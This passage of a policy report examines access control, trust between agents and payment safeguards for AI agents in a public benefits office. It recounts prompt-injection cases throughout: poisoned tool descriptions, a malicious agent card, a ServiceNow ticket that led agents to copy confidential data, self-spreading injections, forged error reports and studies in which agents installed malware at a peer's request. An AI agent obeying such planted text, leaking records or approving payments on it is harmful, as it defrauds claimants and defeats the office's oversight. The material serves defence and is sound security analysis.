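Borrowing the employee's access rights works better for an assistant that serves one person, but it exposes everything that employee can open. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot could reach only what the employee could, yet an outsider could still have extracted that data by sending an email. NIST reports that people commonly hand their own credentials to agents, which makes it hard to tell from the logs afterwards whether the person or the agent acted.

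In the third arrangement, the agent receives a short-lived permit for one task. When a claim is ready for checking, ordinary software looks up who lives at the claimant's address in the population register. It then issues a permit that names the agent, the claim, the registers and the people whose records the agent may read. The permit expires after ten minutes. The neighbour lives at another address, so the permit does not cover him and the income register rejects the query. The agent can still read the husband's record.

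| Arrangement | Neighbour's income | Husband's income | What the log shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own broad account | Available | Available | The agent's name | Anyone who can steer the agent gets the use of all its rights |
| Claimant's rights | Refused | Refused | The claimant's name, as if she had made the query | It blocks necessary checks, and hides the agent's part |
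| Permit for one task | Refused | Available | The agent, the claim and the permit | A badly written rule issues a permit for the wrong person |

The permit is the best of the three for this job, but it works only if the rule for issuing it is sound. If the software copied the household from the claim form without checking, it would authorise the query about the neighbour, and the log would show nothing wrong. The advantage is that the decision is now made by ordinary code, which a programmer can test, instead of by a model that has read the claimant's letter. If the population register is out of date, a husband who moved in last week would be missing from the permit, and an official would have to deal with the claim.

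Permits can also leak, and a bearer token works for whoever presents it. NIST recommends tokens that only the intended service will accept. It also points to the Demonstrating Proof of Possession standard, under which an agent must prove with each request that it holds a matching secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Other specifications, some still in development, would let a permit describe one transaction in detail and lose some of its authority each time one agent passes work to another.

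Tymshare also tried letting the compiler declare whose authority it was using each time it opened a file. Hardy calls this switching hats, and reports that some programs soon needed more than two hats. AI agents add another problem: if the model chooses which authority to use, text written by the claimant can influence the choice.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and he had none for the billing file. In the benefits office, the husband could sign in and release his own income record to the claim, but the claimant could not release the neighbour's. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) proves that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary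 access control, in which a system checks each request against a list of who may do what.

A benefits office is unlikely to persuade six other institutions to rebuild their registers around capabilities. A task permit adds part of the capability idea to the registers' existing checks. Hardy was sceptical of such mixtures, and wrote that in some of them the combined disadvantages outweighed the combined advantages.

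### Why a permission goes stale

A permission check shows only that the agent had the permission at that moment. Suppose the records agent starts work at eight, and the housing register's software confirms its rights and saves the answer "allow". At eleven, a claimant withdraws her claim, so the office no longer has a reason to read her record. Five minutes later the agent, working from an old note in the case file, requests her record. The register uses the saved answer and returns it.

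The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give an example of how an attacker could exploit this. An organisation connects an outside scheduling component to an agent that sorts customer support requests, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker who breaks into the component can use sensitive account functions, because the agent relies on saved decisions instead of a new one for each request. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

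The remedy is to decide again at every request. The six agencies recommend a central policy decision point, a service that applies the organisation's rules whenever an agent asks for something. In the benefits office it could work like this:

1. The records agent sends a query to the housing register, with its permit and fresh proof that it holds its own secret key.
2. A gateway in front of the register holds the query and sends the details to the decision service. They include the agent, the claim, the person and the action.
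3. The decision service looks up the current facts. It checks that the agent is on the office's list of approved agents, that the claim is still open, that the person belongs to it, and that nobody has cancelled the permit.
4. The gateway runs or refuses the query, and records the decision and the reason for it.
5. The next query goes through the same steps, even if it comes a second later.

After the claimant withdraws, the third step fails and the register returns nothing. The same check limits what a thief can do. A thief with a stolen permit and the matching secret key could read one household's records for up to ten minutes, whereas a thief with the agent's standing key could look up anyone in the six registers until somebody cancelled the key.

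The office makes between five and six tool calls a second, which ordinary software can check easily. The bigger drawback is that every payment now depends on the decision service. If it breaks down, the office has to stop work or let queries through unchecked. The six agencies advise that systems should stop and refer uncertain cases to people, which is safer for the registers but leaves claimants waiting for their rent money.

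Checking requests one at a time also doesn't stop an agent from combining records that are harmless separately. A decision service could track what an agent has already read, but someone would still have to decide which combinations are too sensitive.

### Data collected for another purpose

A query can pass all these checks and still be unlawful. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The US Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops a federal agency from giving a person's record to another agency without the person's consent, with exceptions that include routine uses compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. US tax law makes tax returns confidential unless a statute allows their disclosure.

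Suppose employers report wages to the income register for tax purposes, and a statute lets the benefits office use the figures to calculate housing support. A manager then gives the records agent a second job, finding parents who owe child maintenance. The agent already has access to the figures, so nothing technical prevents this. The law may allow the new use, since many countries permit some sharing to collect debts or detect fraud, but a lawyer has to confirm that for each register before the agent starts. Ukraine's plan for Diia to suggest benefits to people who haven't asked for them also raises the question of whether the law allows the new use, even though the plan is meant to help them.

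Human staff face these limits too, but the division of work helps enforce them. An official in the housing team rarely handles child maintenance and can't remember thousands of incomes. An agent can do both jobs within an hour and use figures it remembers from one in the other. Reusing them sends no new query to the income register, so the decision service has nothing to check.

An office can reduce this risk by writing the purpose into each permit and having the register refuse any purpose its rules don't allow. The office also needs a separate memory for each purpose, and labels that stay with the data, as in CaMeL. Even then, the register can check only the purpose stated in the permit, and has to rely on the office to keep to it.

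### The American work on agent identity

The US government has begun work on standards for these problems but has not yet finished one for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. The project would apply existing identity standards to agents and produce a practice guide for organisations.

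Much of the concept paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf. They also ask how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, and whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. The benefits office would face all of these questions on a single housing claim.

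The paper lists OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing permits to software, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program an identity that other systems can verify. It also considers Next Generation Access Control, which bases decisions on the attributes of users and data and can update its rules in response to events such as the closing of a claim.

The project would begin with agents that an organisation runs itself and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. That covers the office's own three agents but not a claimant's AI assistant that signs in with her password to file a claim. NIST says in its August post that organisations may struggle to tell such an agent from the person it acts for, and that work on separate credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage.

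The paper attracted more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST followed its August post with another in October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still gave the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre had published a summary of the responses and was taking further feedback on a rolling basis, but it had yet to issue a draft project description, the step before any building begins. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which federal agencies must now write in place of "AI" under an order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced in September.)

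NIST's other project adapts its main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, published in August 2025, defines a control overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance, tailored from a standard baseline. It proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. These two would specify which of the catalogue's controls an agency should apply to agents, and how.

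NIST has not published a draft of either agent overlay. In early December 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed use cases. The only outline available, from January, was for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify but do not act. The benefits office would need the multi-agent overlay, because its three agents pass work to one another.

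Guidance on the permits is further along. In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. An agency could therefore build much of the permit system now, but it would have to write its own rules for what each agent may do.

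### How well the US tax agency manages human access

Permits and per-request checks work only if an agency knows who should have access and promptly removes it from those who shouldn't. *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026), a May audit report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), gives some idea of how hard that is even with human users. It examined the Enterprise Data Platform, a cloud system that combines data from across the IRS, including more than 360 million individual and 160 million business taxpayer records. The IRS spent about $178 million on the platform between the 2023 and 2025 financial years.

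IRS policy requires a central system to manage every privileged account, the kind that can change settings or install software. The platform had 14 approved privileged accounts, and the central system managed none of them. The platform runs on the Treasury's cloud, which keeps a separate directory of users, and the central system can't manage accounts outside the IRS's own network. The platform team had recorded the problem in January 2024. TIGTA also found that somebody had logged in through a privileged account without approved access, after an error in the manual approval process. The IRS could not produce evidence that anyone had been monitoring these accounts.

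Ordinary accounts had a problem much like the stale permission. Some users kept their access after the IRS withdrew their entitlement, because the entitlement system had not been set up to notify the platform team. The public report redacts the number of users but says that they could reach 38 datasets and that some of them logged in. Four other accounts stayed open after at least 90 days without use, although the rules required them to be disabled. The IRS had to rely on the Treasury to disable them, and the Treasury did this once a month, with a further two weeks for removal.

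The auditors reviewed the access logs and found no unauthorised access to taxpayer records. The platform team had also found the users with outdated access in its own review, and removed them immediately. The IRS agreed with all four of the auditors' recommendations, and in October 2025 it introduced a dashboard for monitoring privileged accounts. The audit covered one platform at one agency, so it can't show how well governments in general control access. But it concerned some of the most sensitive records the US government holds, and the basic failures had lasted for months or years.

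Agents would make the same weaknesses more serious. The central system can't manage accounts outside the IRS network, including the service accounts that programs use, so it might not be able to manage the account of an agent on the platform. The team was reviewing user accounts by hand each month and expected automation to take another nine months. A monthly review may be adequate for employees, who open a limited number of files a day. But the records agent in the benefits office makes 240,000 register queries a day, so if its access stayed open by mistake for 30 days, it could make 7.2 million queries before anyone noticed.

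## Trust between agents

Access controls determine which registers an agent may query, but not what it should accept from another agent. In the benefits office, the payment agent relies entirely on what the intake and records agents wrote in the case file. Trusting those agents involves four separate questions, only two of which can be answered with standard security tools.

### Four questions about one message

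- **Origin.** Did the message come from the agent it names?
- **Alteration and replay.** Has anyone changed the message, or sent an old one again?
- **Truth.** Are the facts in it correct?
- **Entitlement.** Was the sender allowed to ask for this, and was the person behind the request?

Message integrity is the assurance that a message came from the stated sender, unaltered and not replayed. It leaves truth and entitlement open.

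Engineers usually combine three tools to establish trust between agents. One is mutual TLS. Ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, normally requires only the website to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, both ends present a certificate, and the software detects any change to the data in transit. This protection ends when the connection closes. If an intake agent saves a fact on Monday and a payment agent reads it on Thursday, mutual TLS does not protect the fact while it is stored.

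The sender's software calculates a digital signature from the message and a secret key. The signature stays with the message, so anyone with the matching public key can check it later. But a copy of a signed message is as valid as the original, so an intruder could resend last month's payment order. A timestamp and a serial number inside the signed text let the recipient reject old and duplicate orders.

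| Tool | Origin | Alteration and replay | Truth | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | Yes, while the connection is open | Yes, in transit | No | No |
| Digital signature | Yes, unless someone has stolen the key | Alteration only | No | No |
| Signed timestamp and serial number | No | Replay only | No | No |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend mutual TLS for every call between agents, so that a sender can't later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS is weak evidence of this because both ends share the keys that protect the connection, so the recipient could have made up the saved record. An office that may have to prove at an appeal which agent wrote an entry also needs digital signatures.

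Message integrity stops real attacks. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) cites an attack in which an intruder takes over a system by intercepting and rewriting the messages between agents, without compromising any of the agents.

### A signed message that is false

Suppose the benefits office gives each agent a signing key. The intake agent then reads the thief's letter from the earlier example, which says an official has already confirmed a claimant's new account by phone. The agent records the account as confirmed.

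1. The intake agent's software signs the entry, with the time and a serial number.
2. The payment agent's software checks the entry. It came from the intake agent, nobody has changed it, and it is new.
3. The payment agent sends the claimant's money to the thief.

Every check returned the correct result. The signature may even have made things worse, because it makes a stranger's unsupported sentence look like a verified office record.

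Other cases separate the four questions further:

- **An intruder changes the account number in the case file.** The signature no longer matches, so the payment agent's software rejects the entry.
- **An intruder steals the intake agent's key.** The signature is valid on a message the agent never wrote.
- **The intake agent reads the rent correctly and asks for immediate payment, before the records agent has calculated the entitlement.** Every fact is true, but the intake agent has no right to order a payment.
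- **The records agent reports an income that was correct last month.** It is entitled to report the figure and nobody has attacked the office, but the figure is wrong.

Software can check whether an agent is entitled to supply information more easily than it can check whether the information is true. For example, the office can accept an amount only if it was signed with the records agent's key. But this rule checks only the last sender in the delegation chain, which runs from the person who makes a request, through one or more agents, to the system that acts on it. If a claimant's letter has steered the records agent, the payment order will still have a valid signature.

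Agents are also susceptible to claims of authority. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) tested how well groups of agents kept to rules when faced with claims of authority, urgency, appeals to empathy and confusing wording. Claims of authority triggered violations most reliably. The thief's sentence about an official's phone call is such a claim.

This problem is less common between conventional programs because, as *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) observes, they rarely interpret text from another program as new policy. If a name field contains an instruction, a payroll program will print it on the payslip, but an agent may act on it.

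### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), now an open standard, was introduced by Anthropic to connect agents to tools. The system offering the tools runs a program called a server, which lists each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of its inputs. The model reads the list and chooses a tool, the agent's software sends the request, and the server returns the result. The housing register could offer a tool that takes a person's identity number and returns their address and rent.

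*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) lists three ways to abuse tool descriptions. In tool poisoning, the description contains malicious instructions. In tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. In a "rug pull", the supplier changes a harmless description after the customer has approved it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say a description can also mislead without containing instructions, because agents choose persuasively described tools more often. They recommend a standard format without persuasive language.

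*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposal for a more secure protocol, points out that MCP's core specification doesn't define an identity for agents or a way for two agents to authenticate each other. An agency has to add both.

Until July 2026, the Model Context Protocol let an agent's software and a server keep a session open across many requests. The new version removed these sessions, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). Each request now includes the information needed to interpret it, and a server that needs to keep information between requests issues a reference, which the agent passes back as an ordinary tool input. The release note from Model Context Protocol (2026) gives reliability and scalability as the reasons. The change should also make it harder for a server to go on trusting an old session. But the model now handles the reference, so the server should check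 each time that this agent is allowed to use it.

Long working relationships between agents remain a risk under any protocol. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) had models play repeated games with a partner agent and counted how often they checked its work. When the partner was always reliable, the more capable models almost stopped checking. GPT-5.4 mini went from 1.9 checks per game to 1.2 with a reliable partner, but made 2.3 checks per game if the partner had failed once early on. Although the study used games rather than office work, it suggests that a malicious agent could behave well until other agents stop checking its work.

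### The Agent2Agent protocol

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), a case study from nuclear regulation, describes its four parts. An agent card identifies an agent and lists what it can do. A task is a piece of work, messages are what the agents exchange while working on it, and artifacts are the results.

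*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) explains how one agent finds another to do a job. An orchestrator, the agent that hands out work, gets a possible provider's web address and fetches the provider's card from a standard location. The card's text goes into the orchestrator's context window, and the model decides whether to use the provider. If so, the orchestrator sends the task and receives the result.

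In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, each agent has a card that describes its abilities to other agents. A2A has no directory of its own, so an agent may get the address from a curated list, its operator's settings or the provider's website. Version 1.0 of the card has 14 fields, and the ones for authentication and signatures are optional. A valid signature shows who published the card, but the publisher may have lied about the agent's abilities. A stranger can therefore influence which agent is chosen before the two agents have exchanged a message.

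Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency agent, included an instruction to other agents to make it their top recommendation. The reviewers assessed only the cards' text, so an agent with a card they judged harmless could still behave badly. The survey also could not count agents on private networks, where most government agents would probably be.

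A language model can screen cards, with mixed results. GPT-5.5 flagged 89% of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 5% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28, but also 46% of the harmless ones, which would make it useless for automatic approval.

### Harmful requests from a peer agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, the best-known experiment on trust between agents, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models install malware on the computer running the agent. In one set-up the request came from the user, and in another from hidden text in a document the agent retrieved. In the third, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which could run programs. The researchers tried each of six versions of the malicious prompt up to three times on each model, and counted the model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded.

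By that measure, 17 models (94.4%) were vulnerable to the user's request, 15 (83.3%) to the document and all 18 to the peer agent. These shares of models do not directly measure how often an attempt works. The most effective prompt succeeded in 78% of cases through a document and 100% through a peer.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety standards to other agents than to people. Their data support this only modestly. Seventeen models had already obeyed the user, and only one, Llama 4, refused a person and then obeyed an agent. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, had resisted the document but obeyed the user. The second agent's sole job was to carry out the first one's instructions, and it received the bare command without the manipulative text around it. It may have obeyed because of its job description or the cleaner wording as much as any trust in agents.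 The result is still worrying for an office, because a payment agent's job is also to act on what other agents send it.

### False error reports

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, exploited the status reports that agents use to coordinate. They planted a web page or file that looked like an error message, with a notice that the user could open the content only by running it as a program. The agent that read it reported the "error" to the orchestrator, which directed another agent to run the program. The orchestrator had received the attacker's instruction as a status report from one of its own agents, an effect that Triedman and colleagues call laundering.

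They tested three popular frameworks for building agent systems, with versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and ran each variant ten times. The web version of the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the framework and orchestrator, while ordinary prompt injections succeeded in at most 1%. But the ordinary injections came from three published templates, and CAISI's hijacking tests showed how much old attacks can understate a weakness. The results therefore show that laundering worked on these systems, but not that a well-designed ordinary injection would have failed.

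A refusal by one agent did not always protect the system. In one run, the coding agent refused to write a harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a comment warning against running it, and another agent ran it.

The models are now old, but the pattern could easily occur in a benefits office. An attachment might look like an error notice saying the register is offline and staff should use the figures below. If the intake agent reports this as the register's status, the records agent may skip its check.

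### A weak reader and a strong decision-maker

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, November 2026) tested the same problem on current commercial products. It used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which let a strong model delegate reading to a cheaper one. The agents had to use a store of files to answer 180 questions about invented facts. For each question, the store held the true record and at least one forgery. Each forgery had two flaws that a careful reader could notice: it was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that all genuine records had.

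The table gives the number of questions, out of 180, on which the forgery produced a wrong answer.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads the files | Cheaper model reads alone | Strong model uses the cheaper model's report | Strong model uses an equally strong model's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
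| Codex, false archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation to an equally strong model did almost no harm, so the main cause was the cheaper model's careless reading. The paper's title is slightly overstated, because with five forged documents the strong model avoided many of the cheaper model's errors. But it also missed some it should have caught. In 96 of those 180 cases, the cheaper model reported that the forgery lacked proper provenance, and the strong model still accepted the false claim in 21 of those 96.

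Strong models can also be fooled by forged documents. With a forged correction notice, Codex's strong model was wrong on 172 questions when it read the files itself. That notice contained two flaws that a competent forger, of tenancy agreements for example, would leave out. When Wang and Mannby removed both, Claude Code's strong model was wrong on 175 questions.

In a separate simulation, five models had to write a final answer from another agent's report without seeing the original record. When the reporting agent had accepted a falsehood, they repeated it in 751 of 757 cases. When they also received the record, they made no errors in 780 cases. The payment agent is in the same position as the models without the record, since it sees only the conclusions in the case file.

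Another result qualifies the claim that models trust their peers too readily. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never gave up a correct answer merely because another agent contradicted it, whereas the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B did so 51% of the time. But both stronger models gave up the correct answer every time they were shown a forged document. The test concerned facts rather than dangerous commands, so it doesn't directly contradict Lupinacci and colleagues. It suggests that current models are more at risk from false evidence than from another agent's unsupported claims.

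### The ServiceNow agents that recruited each other

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to handle support requests and internal paperwork. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share work. The security company AppOmni showed how someone outside a conversation could exploit this (The Hacker News, November 2025).

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research, created a user account that could submit support tickets but not read other people's. From that account, he submitted a ticket whose description instructed any agent reading it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the submitted one, and to find other agents if it couldn't do so alone. An administrator later asked an agent to categorise the submitted ticket. That agent could only read and summarise, so it recruited a record-management agent, which copied the confidential text where the attacker could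 read it.

The agents ran with the administrator's access rights, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, agents gave a malicious user the administrator role and sent records out by email.

In terms of the four questions, the messages between the agents were authentic and unaltered. The failure was in entitlement, because the record-management agent treated the request as the administrator's even though its content came from someone with no right to the confidential ticket.

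ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. By default, agents on the same channel join one team and can discover each other, and AppOmni found that many administrators didn't know this. Customers can change the settings, but a default that lets a harmless agent use a powerful one undoes the separation of duties that the customer thought it had.

AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring a person to approve each use of a powerful tool. It also recommends monitoring, which it sells. Costello deployed the agents himself, and AppOmni describes no attack by anyone else.

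Naik and colleagues found in *MADBench* (2026) that agents with access controls on the data could still leak sensitive data after an injected data-processing agent misled the orchestrator.

### How an injection spreads

An injection can also make an agent pass the malicious text on. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated this on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. A message causes an agent to write instructions into its own start-up file. OpenClaw loads that file at the start of every session, so the agent follows the instructions each time and sends them to other agents it communicates with.

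The full attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Written warnings to the agent reduced the rate from 65% to 37% at best. Running the agent in a temporary closed environment, where it couldn't change its start-up file, reduced the rate to zero.

An attack can spread between agents that have no direct contact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people who each had a private assistant and exchanged ordinary files. One file contained instructions that an assistant saved in its memory. When the assistant's owner later asked for a new document, the assistant sent the draft through the attacker's server, which inserted another copy of the instructions. The next person's assistant then read that document.

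In groups of 3 to 12 people, the attacker's goal reached an average of 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In groups of 30, it reached 60% to 80% of the Luna assistants. The attack took a lot of testing to develop, including 4,002 runs on Luna. Its main version needs assistants that can upload files to unknown servers, so a government network that blocks such uploads would stop it. A filter on what the assistants saved to memory caught every infected note but wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

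In the benefits office, an injection in one claimant's case file should stay there as long as the agents start each claim with a fresh memory. It could spread if the agents kept shared notes, for example on which landlords' documents they can accept without checking.

### Agents of different agencies

Suppose the records agent asks the tax agency's agent for a claimant's income. The tax agent returns a correctly signed figure for last year's taxable income, which is what the tax agency means by income. The benefits office's housing rules require this month's household income, so the claimant gets the wrong award. Similarly, one agency might call an address "verified" when an official has seen proof of it, and another when the postcode merely exists. The agencies have to define each field precisely, including the period it covers and how it was checked.

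Entitlement is harder to establish across agencies. The tax agency has its own legal duty to protect the figure, so it needs to see the whole delegation chain and apply its own rules rather than simply accept the benefits office's assurance that the office is entitled to it. *InterSAGE* notes that A2A doesn't yet standardise delegation chains or trust between organisations, so the two agencies would have to design both themselves.

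Even when every agency follows its own rules, someone can combine their agents' answers to learn more than any single answer reveals. In an experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about a different weekday, and an attacker combined the replies to reconstruct the professor's weekly schedule. Some attempts failed, but only because the agents relayed the answers incorrectly.

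A dishonest official could locate a woman hiding from a violent partner by getting the area she lives in from one agency, her workplace from another and her child's school from a third, even though no single agency had disclosed her address. A shared log of requests might reveal the pattern, but it would itself be a sensitive record of whom the state is asking about.

### A citizen's own agent

Citizens are also starting to use agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* names two personal agents launched in 2026, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Meta's Muse, which keep a memory and read and write files for their owners. A claimant might ask such an agent to renew her housing claim.

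A signature could show that the form came from an assistant she had linked to her account, but not that she had read it. If the assistant guessed her rent to fill a gap, the office might accuse her of a false statement she never saw. Or the assistant might read a malicious email and withdraw her appeal while renewing the claim, and the withdrawal would come from the right assistant even though she had not authorised it.

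An agency should treat messages from a claimant's AI assistant like any other letter, and ask the claimant herself to confirm anything that gives up a right or changes where her money goes. She should first see the facts in plain language, and her assistant should not be able to confirm for her, since the agency would then have no evidence that she agreed. This rule is better than a ban on assistants, which would be hard to enforce and would hurt people who use one because they find forms difficult.

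An assistant could also ask the state's agent how the award would change under many different circumstances. This is legitimate, because claimants are entitled to know the rules. But if the assistant then reports whichever circumstances pay the most, whether or not they are true, that is fraud, and only a check of the facts would reveal it.

Claimants also need protection from fake government agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes an agent under a legitimate agent's name or a similar one. A fake benefits agent could collect bank details from thousands of assistants. Governments could publish signed agent cards on their official websites, but developers would have to make their assistants check them.

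### Remedies

**Structured fields.** Every message between agents could use the fixed format that would protect the payment agent. Lupinacci and colleagues tested something close to this on three models. They gave the second agent a tool that could only test a network connection. The agent extracted the network address from the malicious request and ignored the rest, so the peer attack failed on all three models. When they instead used a file-search tool with an option to run other programs, the attack succeeded on all three. In a benefits office, a field for "other instructions" could create a similar weakness. Fixed fields also don't prevent an agent from sending false information.

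The entry could state the source of each fact. For the thief's letter, it could state that the letter itself was the only source for the phone confirmation. The payment software could then reject the confirmation without knowing whether the call took place. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that agents show where the key parts of their answers came from.

Wang and Mannby's results give this some support. With five forged documents, the strong model was wrong in 22% of cases when the report mentioned the missing provenance, and in 64% when it didn't. But they found no such link with the false archivist's note. The cheaper model also left the warning out of nearly half its reports on the five documents, so an office should have ordinary software attach sources, as CaMeL does, rather than rely on a model to pass them along.

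The six agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, with each agent's role and keys, and having systems refuse any agent or key not on it. The operator should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. This keeps out impostors, and the listed roles help settle which agents may ask for what. A registry wouldn't have stopped the thief's letter, because the intake agent was on the list and doing its own job.

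**Checking again at the origin** is the only one of the four that tests whether a fact is true. In a trial with Claude Code, the agent was wrong on 15 of 40 questions without protection. Wang and Mannby reduced the errors to 3 by requiring the cheaper model to quote the original record, and to none by having the strong model read the record itself. Simply warning that the files might be unreliable reduced the errors to 1. The trial is too small to rank these methods, and the forgeries were not designed to overcome a warning.

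In the benefits office, the origin has to be something the claimant doesn't control. If the payment agent went back to the tenancy agreement, it would read the hidden line. Ordinary software should instead compare the account number with the register of bank accounts just before each payment, so that the payment agent needs no access to the register. One extra query per claim would add little load, raising the office's total from 480,000 calls a day to 520,000, or about six a second.

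Officials would still have to handle mismatches and facts that are not in any register. But many facts that seem to exist only in a letter have a source the office can check. If an official did phone the claimant about her new account, the office's call log should show it.

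## Agents that can move public money

Several officials normally have to act before public money reaches anyone, and each of them might notice a theft. Agents could take over any of these steps. In the benefits office they have taken over all of them, which speeds up payments but removes most of the points where a person might have stopped a bad one.

### The stages of a payment

The names and the order vary between countries, but most payments pass through six stages.

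| Stage | What happens | What an agent might do | What an attacker would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | The office works out who is owed how much | Calculate an award or a refund | A higher rent on file, or a refund of tax nobody paid |
| Payee details | The office records where to send the money | Update a bank account | The thief's account number |
| Approval | Someone with authority over the budget agrees to the spending | Compare an invoice with the order and approve it | An invoice split to stay under a limit |
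| Certification | An official states formally that the payment is correct and lawful | Collect the evidence and draft the certificate | A summary that omits the problem |
| Release | A separate office sends the order to the bank | Send the day's orders | An extra order, or the same order twice |
| Settlement | The banks move the money | Compare bank statements with the office's records | A false match that hides the theft |

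Governments have mostly used agents in the early stages of handling public money. The Emirates' procurement and tax agents, for example, support the staff who make the decisions. In the benefits office, the records agent calculates the entitlement, and the payment agent then approves, certifies and releases the payment in a single tool call. Once the payment settles, the office has to ask for the money back, so any hold window has to come before settlement.

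An attacker can change a bank account to divert money that the office owes to someone else, or get the office to pay a refund it doesn't owe at all. Suppose a company falsely tells a tax office that it has paid the same bill twice, and hidden text in the letter leads an agent to record the second payment as received. The refund then goes to an account in the company's own name, so a check on the account would find nothing wrong. To catch this, software has to compare each refund with the money that actually arrived.

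A supplier can get around a spending limit by splitting an invoice. If an agent may approve invoices of up to £10,000, a supplier who wants £27,000 for work nobody ordered can send three invoices for £9,000 each. Dishonest suppliers already try this on people. An agent that starts each invoice with a fresh context window is an easier target, because it cannot see the other two. Ordinary software can catch this by adding up what each supplier has received in a month, although a supplier with several registered companies could still avoid the limit.

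### Separation of duties and personal liability

Separation of duties is the rule that no single person controls a payment from beginning to end. US federal law requires this in the last stages of a payment. According to a legal decision by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the officer who releases money may pay only on a voucher certified by the head of an agency or an authorised certifying officer. The releasing officer must also examine the voucher, and is liable for losses caused by failing to do so.

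The certifying officer has even more at stake. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* makes this officer responsible for the facts in the voucher, the calculation and the legality of the payment. The officer must repay the government if an inaccurate certificate leads to an improper payment. This liability is automatic, and the officer can only petition for relief afterwards, according to *Job Aid 2*, training material from the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments.

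The head of GAO may grant relief on either of two grounds. One requires, among other things, that the government received value for its money, which rules out most thefts. The other requires that the officer relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth "by reasonable diligence and inquiry".

This threat works only on people, since an agent has no salary to lose. It gives an official a strong reason not to sign for an agent whose work she can't check. If she certifies a payment based on an agent's summary that a hidden instruction has distorted, it is unclear whether she has shown reasonable diligence. The rule dates from 1941, and its wording doesn't settle whether a language model's summary is an official record. An agency that uses agents at this stage should get a legal ruling before the first loss. Otherwise its officials will either refuse to sign or sign everything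 and hope for relief.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a case in which several agents in a fully automated chain together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Nobody can establish which agent or design choice caused the error, because each agent made only a small part of the decision and the logs are scattered. The American law avoids this problem by naming one person in advance.

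### Matching payments against other records

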